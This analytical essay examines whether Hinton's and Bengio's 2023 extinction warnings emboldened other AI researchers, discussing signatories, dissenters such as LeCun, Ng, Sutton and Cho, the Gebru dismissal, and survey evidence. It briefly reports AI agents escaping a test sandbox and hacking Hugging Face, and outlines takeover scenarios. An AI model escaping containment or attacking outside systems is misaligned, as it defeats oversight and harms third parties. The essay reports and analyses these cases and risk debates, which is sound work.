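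McKibben told KSL he signed because the world had failed to heed early warnings about climate change 35 years before, and he thought it would be smart to think AI through "before it's all a done deal". His reason had nothing to do with Hinton and little to do with ChatGPT.

Among computer scientists, Andrew Barto and David Silver are plausible examples of new speakers. Barto co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and Silver helped create AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Both had more technical authority than most people who had warned about extinction before 2023. But the list gives only a name, a title and an employer, so it doesn't show whether either man had said something similar in an interview or lecture years earlier.

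A researcher could start checking by comparing the signers with those of earlier letters. This would show that Krakovna had spoken up before, but it would miss McKibben, whose warning was in a book. It would also produce false matches, because an earlier signature doesn't prove earlier concern. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* points out that LeCun agreed to the Asilomar Principles, an earlier set of guidelines on AI, although he is sceptical of existential risk. To sort the list properly, the researcher would have to search talks, interviews and social media for each of the 350 people, then ask those who seemed to be new whether they had hidden their worry for years or had only begun to worry after trying GPT-4.

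### Executives and their reasons

The executives are the easiest signers to identify, but their decisions to sign are the hardest to interpret. Sam Altman of OpenAI, for example, had already voiced concern publicly before he signed. In mid-May he told a Senate subcommittee that if the technology went wrong it could "go quite wrong", and he asked for regulation. A week before the statement, he and two colleagues published a proposal for an international agency modelled on the one that oversees nuclear energy.

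The statement also committed the companies to nothing, so an executive could sign it and look responsible without slowing development. Some critics told journalists at the time that such warnings advertised the power of the companies' products. An executive can have these motives and really be worried too, so his signature is weak evidence for or against his sincerity.

Hassabis told Mallaby that he "thought long and hard about signing" and would have liked an extra sentence about the benefits of AI. He signed because he thought it important for credible people to oppose the idea that there was no risk at all, which he said LeCun encouraged. He said that if anyone now cited LeCun to show that a debate about safety was unnecessary, others could reply that Hinton, Bengio, Amodei and Hassabis all thought it worth having.

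Hassabis was offering something close to what Bursztyn and colleagues call social cover, rather than seeking it. He ran one of the world's leading AI laboratories and hardly needed Hinton's protection. He valued the two laureates' names because they would help to answer LeCun, the third laureate. By his account, LeCun's dismissals helped to bring about the statement.

Mallaby's book came out almost three years after the statement, so Hassabis may have tidied up his reasons. But he took a similar position in *The great debate*, a Guardian interview from the autumn of 2023. He said that he was obviously not in the pessimistic camp, "otherwise I wouldn't be working on it", and that he did not belong with those who saw nothing to worry about either.

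### What a signature meant

When the center's announcement was released, a commenter on it wrote that none of the 350 signatories could now deny having said that AI could cause extinction. He later added that this might not be true. His doubt was justified, because on 1 June, two days after the release, the security expert Bruce Schneier, one of the signatories, made almost exactly that denial.

Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he didn't think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had signed the statement because he grouped AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons as a risk to take seriously but not panic about. He admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction" and less to the comparisons, and concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements. His name was still on the list of signatories in 2024.

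Schneier's mistake may be unusual, but even people who read the sentence correctly could mean very different things by signing it. Lila Ibrahim, who was Google DeepMind's chief operating officer when she signed, told Fortune (2026) that the chance of extinction was "not zero" and that anything more precise would be a guess. Yudkowsky thinks extinction is close to certain unless governments stop the technology. A person with either view could support making the risk a global priority.

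Schneier also quoted three critics of the statement, Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, who thought most signers believed runaway AI was still some way off and would take a significant scientific advance. He agreed with them. They were guessing at what other people believed, but nothing in the 22-word statement contradicts their guess. Hendrycks told KSL that nobody was saying the chatbots of the day posed such a danger, and compared the signers to the nuclear scientists of the 1930s who gave warnings before anyone had built a bomb.

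The statement's vagueness makes the signatures poor evidence of what the signatories believed, but it probably also made the statement better cover for other researchers who wanted to speak. A researcher at a faculty meeting could cite 350 names in support of taking extinction seriously, and few of her colleagues would know that one signatory had misread the sentence or that another meant only "not zero". They would learn from the list that respectable people, including Schneier for the first two days, were willing to be publicly associated with the word "extinction".

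### Later in 2023

In late October, Hinton and Bengio signed another text, "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress". As Brownell summarised it, AI could end sickness and help save the environment if people handle it well, but if they don't, a malevolent superintelligence could take control of financial systems, militaries and supply chains.

The other scientists on this paper committed themselves to much more than a 22-word statement, so their names are better evidence of what they believed. Their reasons for joining are less clear. The title suggests that the speed of the technology persuaded them. But they were also publishing alongside the pioneers, which gives a junior author a lot of protection, and a joint paper doesn't show whether each author would have made the argument alone.

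Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, spoke alone. He had been sceptical of deep learning and had publicly criticised earlier versions of GPT. In a podcast interview posted at the end of June, which *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* excerpts at length, he said that he now found its progress terrifying and thought about it every day. He expected machines to eclipse people, perhaps in five years and perhaps in twenty, and to become as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches. He was unsure whether the machines would also destroy humanity, but called it "certainly conceivable".

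Hofstadter cited the technology as his reason. He had once thought that anything like a human mind was hundreds of years away. Then computers beat the best players at chess and Go, learned to translate and began to write poetry. The design of language models, in which signals pass through the network in only one direction, especially surprised him. He said he would never have thought that deep thinking could come out of such a system, and that this showed he was naive.

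Hofstadter mentioned Hinton when asked what people could learn from earlier inventions that had frightened them. He recalled an interview in which Hinton had said that part of him regretted his life's work and that the new systems might be as important as the wheel. So Hofstadter knew about Hinton's warning before he gave his own. But he brought it up as a comparison, after describing how his beliefs had collapsed, and he didn't say that it had changed his mind or made it easier to speak.

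The person who compiled the excerpts wrote that Hofstadter had been saying such things in private since at least 2014. That makes him one of the better candidates for latent concern, since he criticized deep learning in public while privately fearing where it was going. But the compiler later added that there was earlier material, which had also gone largely unnoticed. Hofstadter may have become more willing to speak after Hinton's warning, or journalists and colleagues may have become more willing to listen. It is hard to tell these explanations apart by counting the follow-on statements that made the news in 2023.

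## Who refused to join, and did the warnings make anyone's position harder?

Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng, Richard Sutton and Kyunghyun Cho did not sign the extinction statement, though all four were eminent enough to appear near the top of its list of signatures and knew or admired the pioneers. They rejected the warning for different reasons, and LeCun and Ng were, if anything, more dismissive in 2026 than in 2023.

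### LeCun and the jet engine

LeCun agreed with Hinton about more than the headlines suggested. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reports that two weeks after the extinction statement, LeCun told a press event in Paris that there was "no question" machines would eventually outsmart people. But he thought this was many years away, and he called the idea of a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous".

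LeCun thought people who fear a takeover are projecting human nature onto machines. In a television debate that the Rotman School of Management published in condensed form, the host read out a tweet in which he wrote that engineers can make AI "both super-intelligent and submissive to humans". He added that even among humans, intelligent individuals don't necessarily want to dominate. In Paris he said that an AI would run in a data centre with an off switch, and that people who realised a system was unsafe could choose not to build it. He compared the worriers to someone asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody could have answered, because nobody had invented it yet, but engineers later made it extremely reliable.

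The point about human nature doesn't fully answer Hinton's argument, in which the robots seek power only because it helps with their task. Jérémie Harris, co-founder of Gladstone AI, gave much the same reply in the television debate. LeCun's position depends on engineers being able to rule out such sub-goals, and Bengio had concluded by then that nobody knew how to do that.

The turbojet comparison is a better argument. Engineers made jets safe by studying failures and fixing them, which works if the early failures are small enough to survive. Hinton thinks the worst AI failure would not be survivable. In an October 2026 interview quoted in Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a 'Corrupt, Senile Felon'*, he said that if AI takes over, "you don't get a second chance". LeCun, who expects many chances to fix failures, said in Seoul that month that AI improves gradually in many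 separate fields, so no system will suddenly appear with the power to rule humanity (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학*). He also opposed calls to slow development.

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Hinton said this kind of thing used to be science fiction. LeCun, who had by then left Meta and founded the company AMI Labs, had "zero concerns". He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents had done what people asked of them and that the "sandboxes", the sealed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He may well be right about the cause. But by his own account a leading laboratory had designed its containment badly, which is an awkward example for his 2023 argument that experts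 could be trusted to keep AI safe. He could answer that OpenAI will now build better sandboxes, just as engineers built better jets.

### Ng asks how it would happen

Ng (2023), who founded Google's deep-learning research team, Google Brain, responded to the extinction statement in *Existential Risk?*, an open letter to his readers. He wrote that he didn't understand how AI could lead to human extinction. He accepted that it brought other risks, including bias, job losses and concentration of power, but expected it to do far more good than harm. He said he would talk to people who might be able to explain the danger, and asked his readers to suggest some.

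This request was reasonable, because the 22-word statement describes no mechanism and Hinton's story about the robots is only an outline. An engineer would want to know which system gets which powers, and why nobody notices in time.

Ng also compared the alarm to earlier panics about cars and elevators, but he noted that prominent scientists supported this one. He felt an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind, especially because he highly respected some of the people who were worried. The pioneers had changed how he treated the subject, though his beliefs stayed the same. He would probably have listened to a junior colleague who brought up extinction with him that month.

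By 2026 he was less patient. After a new round of warnings from researchers that September, he called fears of extinction "much more science fiction than science" in an interview reported in NDTV's *Much More Science Fiction Than Science*. A few weeks later he told an audience in New Delhi that the Hugging Face attack had exposed engineering problems. NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026) reports that he made a comparison like LeCun's, saying that people can't control aeroplanes perfectly but control them pretty well after decades of finding and fixing faults. He was now mostly attacking companies, rather than answering scientists he respected as he had in 2023.

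### A refusal to Bengio and a refusal to sign anything

Sutton turned down Bengio's request to sign the pause letter. He had read books by Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Tegmark and found their scenarios implausible. "I look for it, and I do not see an argument," he told Brownell. He thought the letters were part of a deliberate campaign to shift the Overton window, and the Center for AI Safety had indeed announced that aim. He also said he was "extremely disappointed" in Bengio and Hinton, who in his view had gone over to "the side of fear" without offering any worthwhile arguments.

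Nobody asked Sutton to sign the extinction statement, and he guessed this was because he would obviously refuse. Skipping likely refusers saves an organiser time, but it means readers of the list can't tell how many eminent people would have said no.

Sutton and Andrew Barto built the field of reinforcement learning together and shared the 2024 Turing Award for that work. Barto had signed the extinction statement, and Sutton disagreed with him about the warnings, as LeCun did with Hinton and Bengio.

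In 2026 Sutton founded Oak Lab in Toronto with a former student. According to The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton's new venture*, he thinks current language models are a dead end and wants to build agents that learn continuously from experience. He doesn't appear to have said anything new about extinction. His doubts about language models give him a reason to discount warnings that ChatGPT prompted, though someone could share those doubts and still worry about the agents he hopes to build.

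Cho, a professor at New York University whose work on machine translation helped lead to the technology behind ChatGPT, had the closest ties to the three laureates. Bengio had supervised him, and he had worked with all three. In June 2023 he told VentureBeat that he had immense respect for them, that he had never signed a petition of this kind, and that talk of extinction was "sucking the air out of the room". He wanted politicians to discuss the harms and benefits AI was already producing.

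He objected most to the way people were using the pioneers' names. He said machine learning has always been the work of thousands of people, but the letters put Hinton and Bengio at the top and brought back the story of the "hero scientist". In terms of the earlier example, he didn't think anyone should have a weight of 3. He said "My authority is not well-calibrated", so he also avoided telling people his own view of AI risk.

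Cho did not share Ana's or Ben's reason for keeping quiet about his estimate. Ana feared for her reputation, and Ben had hardly thought about the subject. No laureate's example would make Cho more willing to speak. As one would expect, he seems to have made no prominent statement about extinction in 2026.

His objection is a good one against anyone who treats Hinton's estimate as a measurement. It is weaker against a researcher who mentions Hinton only to show that the worry is respectable, because she isn't asking anyone to accept the estimate on Hinton's authority.

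### Cover for sceptics

In the television debate, the host asked Pedro Domingos, an emeritus professor of computer science at the University of Washington, whether Hinton's warning gave him pause. Domingos called Hinton a great researcher who was also an anarchist and "a bit other-worldly". He then quoted LeCun, a Turing laureate like Hinton, who had answered the idea that an AI might want to take over by saying that AIs don't want anything. Harris, on the other side, said it was no coincidence that Hinton was on board.

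Aidan Gomez contradicted Hinton publicly even though Hinton had invested in Cohere, the company Gomez ran. Gomez had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT. Two days after the news of Hinton's resignation, O'Brien (2023), in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*, quoted Gomez complaining of fearmongering "detached from the reality" of what the systems could do. He thought an AI could cause extinction only if people gave it access to nearly all of society's most sensitive systems.

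Chris Manning, a Stanford computer scientist whom Ng cited in his letter, said that the field had a "large, quiet majority" who were building useful software and did not share the fears of a loud minority. Hendrycks had claimed almost the reverse, that many people were worried in private. Both could be partly right, since many of the researchers surveyed took the risk seriously but very few called it their main concern.

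### The people who had already lost their jobs

The most bitter response to Hinton came from former Google colleagues who had criticised AI years earlier. Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's Ethical AI group, co-wrote a paper in 2020 about the harms of large language models, including the prejudices they absorb from internet text. Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023) recounts what followed. Google told the employees who co-wrote the paper to take their names off it. Gebru said she would if the company made its research review more transparent, and that otherwise she would consider resigning. She also sent colleagues an email accusing Google of "silencing marginalized voices", and learned the next day that she no longer worked there.

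Google maintained that Timnit Gebru had resigned. Jeff Dean, its head of AI, said the paper she had co-written raised valid concerns but ignored too much relevant research. In 2021 he apologised for how the company had handled her exit. That year Google also fired Margaret Mitchell, another leader of the ethics team. Meredith Whittaker, who had organised employees against a contract for military drones, says Google forced her out in 2019, while the company says she chose to leave.

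Mitchell told O'Brien that she was upset Hinton had not spoken out while he held a powerful position at Google, especially after Gebru's departure. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*, Whittaker argued more generally that raising concerns works only if the people who raise them are safe, so a colleague who stays silent when a company retaliates is "tacitly endorsing" the punishment. If she is right, Hinton's silence in 2020 may have discouraged some of the same researchers his 2023 warning made more willing to speak.

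When CNN asked Hinton about Gebru, he said that the ethics researchers had "rather different concerns from mine", which were not "as existentially serious" as machines taking over, and that it is easier to voice concerns after leaving a company (West Hawaii Today, 2023). He later told Rolling Stone that he had not interacted with Gebru at Google, and that he had not commented on her firing because colleagues he trusted disagreed about it. He added that bias and discrimination "need to be confronted urgently", but still considered them a less serious threat to humanity than replacement by machines.

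Hinton could have defended researchers' freedom to publish without deciding who was right about Gebru's exit, although the conflicting accounts were a decent reason to stay out of the personnel dispute itself. Many less eminent people did take a side. By mid-December 2020, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 others had signed a petition that described her dismissal as "unprecedented research censorship" (MIT Technology Review, 2020). Hinton left Google before he gave his warnings, which few of his colleagues could afford to do.

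Gebru lost her job. Thalen notes in *Google's ex-AI chief praised for speaking out* that she also faced a wave of online harassment. Hinton got respectful interviews. Their difference in rank surely explains some of the contrast, but it might also matter that Gebru was still an employee, is a Black woman, and was writing about different harms. Whittaker thought it notable that women, particularly women of colour, had raised concerns early and been easy to ignore.

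The three DeepMind researchers who signed the pause letter were still at DeepMind when they signed the extinction statement two months later. They weren't laureates, and they worked for the same parent company as Gebru had, so their case helps to show whether the subject of a warning mattered apart from the speaker's rank. Gebru's paper dealt with a technology that Google was already using in its search engine, and with harms that people could check and blame on the company. The extinction warnings were about future systems from the whole industry rather than a particular product. Researchers at Google seem to have taken less risk by discussing extinction than by criticising the company's products, though the cases are three years apart and the company's attitude may also have changed.

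Mitchell and Whittaker also feared that Hinton would draw attention away from present harms, but it is harder to show that he did. In the summer of 2023 President Biden invited Joy Buolamwini, who had studied errors in facial recognition with Gebru, to a discussion of AI's risks, and the White House supported a public test of chatbots that the ethics researcher Rumman Chowdhury helped to run. Buolamwini and Chowdhury might have had more attention without the extinction warnings, or the warnings might have made politicians more interested in AI of every kind.

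### Who gains from the fear?

Some critics thought the warnings served companies' interests. In New Delhi, Ng said companies might exaggerate the danger of AI to gain publicity, to persuade investors that the technology must be powerful, and to encourage governments to pass rules that keep out competitors, especially those that give their models away. Amir Hajian of Arteria AI, a Toronto company, had made the last point to Brownell in 2023, saying that costly safety rules would let big technology companies "build a moat" against smaller firms.

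LeCun disagrees with Ng about the publicity. He told Forlini that executives who say AI could kill everyone are running "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", because they terrify the public. Perhaps frightening talk impresses investors but repels customers. In that case, a company's motive would depend on whom it most needed to please, and nobody could infer it from the warning.

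These motives fit the pioneers less well than the executives who also signed. Hinton had left Google, and Bengio had never worked for a technology giant. Whittaker pointed out that Hinton had invested in AI start-ups, but one was Cohere, whose chief executive was publicly complaining about such warnings.

Other critics focused on funding. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety had both received money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker close to effective altruism and funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. VentureBeat noted that the center got over 90% of its funding from Open Philanthropy. Anthony Aguirre told Brownell that the institute had taken nothing from Open Philanthropy since 2020 and was not affiliated with effective altruism. The center gave her no on-the-record response.

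Bengio told Brownell that he didn't identify as an effective altruist and that his work on the letters was essential to protect democracy and humanity from AI's "immediate and potential threats". He did not directly answer her question about whether the movement's ideas had influenced him. Brownell observed that Open Philanthropy also funds the research centre of Stuart Russell, whose book first made Bengio think seriously about extinction. But he became alarmed because of ChatGPT rather than the book, so the donors had little to do with his change of mind.

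Cho told Brownell that academics "are always craving funding" and that the abundance of grants had probably influenced some of the younger ones who were moving into the field. If so, money rather than the warnings could explain their willingness to speak. An assistant professor who has a grant has less to fear from her department when she discusses extinction, regardless of what Hinton says. Cho named no examples, though, and a researcher may apply for such a grant because she is already worried.

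### Is extinction the right priority?

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), the critics whom Schneier quoted, accepted that AI might one day wipe out humanity but denied that preventing this should be a global priority now. They argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important, and that people would be able to do terrible harm with AI long before an AI could do it alone. They worried that rules aimed at rogue machines would strengthen AI companies, whose leaders were already well placed to use AI to gather wealth and power.

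They then argued that signatories who believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should demand that the companies shut down their data centres. Signatories who thought the danger was some way off and depended on an unforeseen scientific advance should, they argued, first deal with the harms AI was already causing and build institutions that could handle later ones.

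The dilemma is uncomfortable for an executive who signs a warning and then trains a larger model. It works less well against Bengio, who forecast human-level AI in 5 to 20 years. A danger that far off is no reason to switch everything off today, but it needs attention now if a solution could take ten years to find. Bengio could also accept much of the critics' programme, since he wanted governments to register and audit AI companies, which would help with present harms too.

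A researcher who agreed with those who refused to join could say so without calling anyone a crank. Her disagreement with Hinton would be about what to do first, and many signatories might have shared it.

### Complaints from Canadian companies

If the pioneers made concern about extinction more respectable, they might also have made scepticism less respectable. Canada is a good place to look for this effect, because Hinton and Bengio both live there and have the government's attention.

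Nicole Janssen runs AltaML, an AI company in Edmonton, with her husband. She told Snyder (2023), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to humanity?*, that she first ignored the extinction statement because it was "so outlandish". Learning that well-known people had signed it prompted her to speak against it, and she wrote on LinkedIn that "inciting fear around AI isn't the solution". She saw "two camps" in the field, one driven by fear and the other by opportunity.

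That June she joined Hinton, Bengio and several executives at a discussion hosted by Chrystia Freeland, then deputy prime minister. She said afterward that "We're all very closely aligned" and that people were looking at different sides of the same coin. In November she told Brownell she was relieved that Canadian policymakers weren't fixating on doomsday.

Two years later she was more critical, arguing in Patriquin (2025), *They say Canada's AI industry has a doom-and-gloom problem*, that frightening talk had left Canadians knowing too little about AI, which had made companies slower to adopt it. She held Bengio and Hinton chiefly responsible. Benjamin Bergen, the outgoing president of the Council of Canadian Innovators, said the country had missed big opportunities. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, valued the two men's commitment but wondered whether other people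 should lead on other aspects of innovation.

Bengio replied that scientists have a duty to warn the public about significant risks, and that AI must be safe and reliable for the industry to keep growing.

Canada's rank near the bottom of a 2025 KPMG survey of AI training and literacy is weak evidence that the warnings did harm, since people in every other country could read them too. Patriquin himself wrote "Coincidence or not" when he mentioned the ranking. None of the critics named a contract, a grant or a job that anybody had lost because of Hinton or Bengio. Janssen was serving on the government's AI advisory council alongside Bengio when she criticised him, and she acknowledged that people came to Canada to study because of the two men. The critics have a product to sell and are complaining that famous researchers in their own country make it sound dangerous. They could be right about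 the effect on sales, but they haven't documented it.

Patriquin had a better-documented complaint about Bengio's credibility. In April 2023 he heard Bengio say that chatbots could become "as destructive as nuclear bombs" in as little as two years, and by December 2025 this had not happened. Bengio had said "could", so this doesn't prove him wrong. Hinton defends his own warnings in the same way, telling the Guardian in 2026 that he was describing a serious possibility and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. But colleagues who cite a laureate for protection rely on his reputation, and that protection weakens a little each time an alarming date passes without incident.

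The best-known sceptics have done well since 2023. LeCun and Sutton have started new laboratories, Sutton has won a Turing Award, and Ng still addresses large audiences. Powerful people have also taken similar positions. Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings 'More Science Fiction Than Science'* reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and President Trump all opposed a broad slowdown in September 2026. Junior sceptics may have had a harder time. A postdoc whose salary comes from a safety grant might well keep her doubts about extinction to herself, as Ana once did with her fears. Cho's remark about funding is the closest thing to evidence available.

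## Did the pioneers' warnings cause the statements that followed?

A worried researcher who spoke up in June 2023 might have been prompted by any of several developments of the previous year. She could now test her fears on ChatGPT and GPT-4, and two organisations had written public statements she could sign. Newspapers were covering the subject, and two Turing laureates agreed with her.

If the pioneers caused her statement, she would have kept quiet had they said nothing and everything else that spring stayed the same. OpenAI would still have released GPT-4 and the organisers would still have written their letters, but Hinton would have retired without comment and Bengio would have signed nothing. This scenario is odd because ChatGPT was much of what alarmed the two men. Some of ChatGPT's effect on other researchers may have come through Hinton and Bengio, and the question is how much of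 it those researchers would have felt anyway.

### Five explanations

Each explanation would leave somewhat different traces.

| If this was the main cause | New statements should begin | They should come mostly from | The speakers should say | Private estimates of the risk should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton and Bengio made speaking less risky | in late March, when Bengio signed the pause letter, and again from 1 May | people with old worries and a lot to lose | that they had worried for years | stay the same |
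| ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed many minds at once | from December 2022, with a jump in mid-March | people whom language models surprised, whatever they had to lose | that the systems surprised them | rise |
| The pause letter made the subject acceptable | in late March | people with any serious worry about AI | that they wanted to join a debate | stay the same |
| Organisers offered an easy text to sign | on the days the organisers published | people the organisers could reach | that they agreed with the text | stay the same |
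| Reporters noticed worries that people had already voiced | when the news was busiest | people who had spoken before | what they had said before | stay the same |

These causes can also work together. GPT-4 could have frightened an assistant professor in March, Hinton's warning could have eased her fears about her reputation in early May, and an email from the Center for AI Safety could have given her something to sign three weeks later. If she would have stayed silent had any one of the three been missing, then all three caused her to sign.

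### What the dates can settle

Bengio signed the pause letter about a month before the New York Times reported that Hinton had left Google, so Hinton's departure can't explain Bengio's signature. It also can't explain why Eric Horvitz signed the second letter that spring, or why the three DeepMind researchers signed the pause letter. Whatever prompted these people to sign had done so by early April, only weeks after GPT-4 came out.

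Bengio's example could have encouraged other researchers to speak from late March onwards. But his signature became public with the pause letter, so nobody can use dates to separate his influence from the letter's. His example may have mattered more to colleagues than to the public. In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) observed that only a few signatories, such as Elon Musk and Max Tegmark, had made their opinions widely known.

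The jump on 30 May is weak evidence of when people became willing to speak, because the Center for AI Safety chose the day. The Future of Life Institute also collected names in advance. According to Struckman and Kupiec, it personally approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures in the weeks before it published the pause letter, so they signed before they could see how anyone would react. A list collected this way doesn't show whether a professor signed because of Hinton or would have signed in February if someone had asked her.

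The organisers' efforts therefore explain the date of the extinction statement and probably much of the length of its signatory list, but not why people agreed to sign. Brena and Sutton both turned down personal requests to sign a letter that spring, so being asked was not enough to make someone sign.

Some statements looked new only because the press had started paying attention. After Hinton resigned, newspapers repeated what he had told an interviewer in March about extinction. Hofstadter had voiced his fears for years, mostly unnoticed. Anyone who dates concern by news coverage will count people like Hofstadter as new speakers in 2023 and may credit Hinton with prompting them.

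### Tegmark's account

Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, asked Tegmark six months after the pause letter what he had been trying to accomplish. Tegmark said there had been "a huge amount of pent up anxiety", but that people were afraid to express it in case others branded them "Luddite scaremongers". He said his main goal was to legitimise the worry and make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down, and that he had never expected an immediate pause.

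Tegmark was well placed to know about such fears, since his institute had asked hundreds of people to sign and presumably heard why some hesitated. He also had a motive to describe the letter this way, because it had not led to the pause it called for, and an organiser in that position will look for another measure of success. The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter"* reports that he considered the letter a success because it had led to mainstream acceptance of AI's potential dangers.

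Tegmark had already stated the goal in his email to Brena in May, so he didn't invent it as late as September to save face. But when Albergotti asked what impact the letter had had, Tegmark gave no example of an AI researcher speaking for the first time. He mentioned Senate hearings, politicians who suddenly felt comfortable asking questions, people from outside AI who weighed in, and later an opinion poll in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause.

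Later in the interview, Tegmark gave another reason for the earlier silence. He said people hadn't worried so much before because they thought they had decades to sort the problem out, and that he now saw "a huge shift in timelines" among researchers and company leaders. A researcher who wasn't worried in 2021 had nothing to hide, so fear of ridicule can't have kept her quiet. Tegmark may have had different people in mind in the two answers. Still, his second answer is close to the ChatGPT explanation, even though he had the most reason to credit the letter.

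### What signatories said about themselves

Struckman and Kupiec, two students at MIT, asked some of the pause letter's signatories directly. For a course in spring 2023, they emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses they could find and nearly all of the early ones at MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions, and spoke to 21 people. Their paper has not been peer-reviewed, but everyone they interviewed read and approved what it says about them.

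Almost nobody who signed the pause letter had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but signed because he thought AI was too important to leave to the free market. Most of the others wanted the attention of developers, regulators or the public, and their worries ranged from phishing emails to the treatment of content moderators in Kenya. So even if the letter made it safer to criticise the race between AI companies, it isn't clear that it made it safer to talk about extinction.

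Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons, but that it could affect the public "given the main signatories." His remark suggests that famous names could draw in other people without making them less afraid. A researcher gains little by signing a letter that everyone will ignore, however safe it is to sign. If Hinton's name on it leads her to expect that people will read it, she has more reason to sign, even though she risks as much as before. Someone who saw only her signature would probably conclude that Hinton's name had made signing safer for her.

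Peter Reiner of the University of British Columbia came closest to describing social cover, but for companies rather than researchers. He believed the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious and thought they had slowed down, though he admitted it was impossible to know.

Struckman and Kupiec do not list relief from the fear of ridicule among the signers' motives, but this counts only slightly against Tegmark's account. They asked people why they had signed, and most people will answer that by talking about AI. To learn about fear, they would have needed to ask what had kept each person from speaking in 2022, and even then a professor might not admit to two students that she had been afraid of looking silly. They also wrote to the earliest signers, who probably had the lowest thresholds for speaking and so least needed others to speak first.

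The interviews show that Andrew Barto, who signed the extinction statement and was on the short list of possible new speakers in May, had already raised the problem publicly. When Struckman and Kupiec interviewed him as a signatory of the pause letter, he pointed them to the last section of his textbook on reinforcement learning, which discusses Norbert Wiener and the danger that a machine will give you what you asked for instead of what you wanted. That textbook, the standard one in his field, came out before Hinton left Google.

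### Did researchers change their minds?

Estimates of extinction risk barely changed between the AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and 2023, though they should have risen if Hinton and Bengio had persuaded researchers in large numbers. If the warnings instead made speaking out less risky for researchers' reputations, the estimates need not have changed. Grace and colleagues told recipients that they would anonymise the results, and researchers have no reputation to protect in an anonymous survey. The flat estimates therefore fit a fall in reputational risk better than mass persuasion.

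They would be just as flat if the pioneers had no effect on anyone. But something did change researchers' minds about dates. Between the surveys of 2016 and 2022, the year by which respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved one year earlier. Over the next fourteen months it moved thirteen years earlier, and the corresponding date for automating every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116. A common shock such as the release of ChatGPT could easily have caused this, and the shorter timelines may have been enough to make some people speak.

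The surveys also can't detect persuasion among the few hundred people who signed. AI Impacts collected about 21,800 authors' names for the 2023 survey. If all 350 signers of the extinction statement had been among them, and Hinton had raised each one's estimate from 1% to 31%, the average across all the authors would have risen by about half a percentage point. The comparison between the two years is uncertain by several points, so a change that small wouldn't be noticeable. The surveys are still evidence against mass persuasion.

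AI Impacts also did not measure willingness to speak. A researcher could have put the risk at 10% in both years but felt able to say so in a seminar only in the second.

Surveying the same people twice gives a much clearer picture of persuasion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys from a Harvard event. Nate Soares, who runs a research institute devoted to existential risk from AI, argued there that sufficiently advanced AI threatens extinction. Of the 89 people who answered both before and after, 29 raised their estimate of the risk and 6 lowered it. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs.

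These people had chosen to attend a talk on extinction, and Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study. An hour of argument is also very different from a headline. But if researchers respond in a similar way, Hinton would mostly have persuaded people like Ben, who works with medical images, and hardly changed the estimate of someone like Ana, who had thought about the risk for years. Kestin and Soares, too, asked about beliefs, so even a clear result of this kind would not show whether Ana now felt safe to speak.

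### The trouble with former students

Former students seem an obvious place to look for the pioneers' influence. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 30% of them warned about extinction within a year of their old supervisor, compared with 5% of other researchers of the same age. That difference alone would not show that the supervisors had emboldened them.

But students choose their supervisors, and David Krueger, who was already worried about superintelligence, chose Bengio partly for that reason. If ten students had come to Montreal for similar reasons and all had spoken out in 2023, they would have looked like Bengio's followers even if none of them had heard his warnings.

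Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, consider why Ian might jump off a bridge if his friend Joey did. Joey might inspire him to jump, which is contagion. The two might have become friends because they both like thrills, which is homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties. Or they might both be on a collapsing bridge, where jumping is safer than staying. Similarly, GPT-4 may have prompted both the pioneers and other AI researchers to speak out in 2023.

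The difficulty doesn't go away with more data of the same kind. Shalizi and Thomas show why with a chain of causes:

Y(supervisor) ← X(supervisor) → tie ← X(student) → Y(student)

Whether a person speaks depends partly on a trait that nobody has recorded, such as an early belief that neural networks could match the brain. If Bengio speaks, that is evidence that he has the trait. Since similar people tend to work together, it is also evidence that his student has it. Knowing that he spoke therefore helps to predict that she will, even if he has no influence on her.

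An investigator can compare students with other researchers who match them on age, field and employer, but matching only accounts for traits she has recorded. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a study of an instant-messaging network that matched users on 46 characteristics, and they point out that unrecorded similarities could still have been mistaken for contagion.

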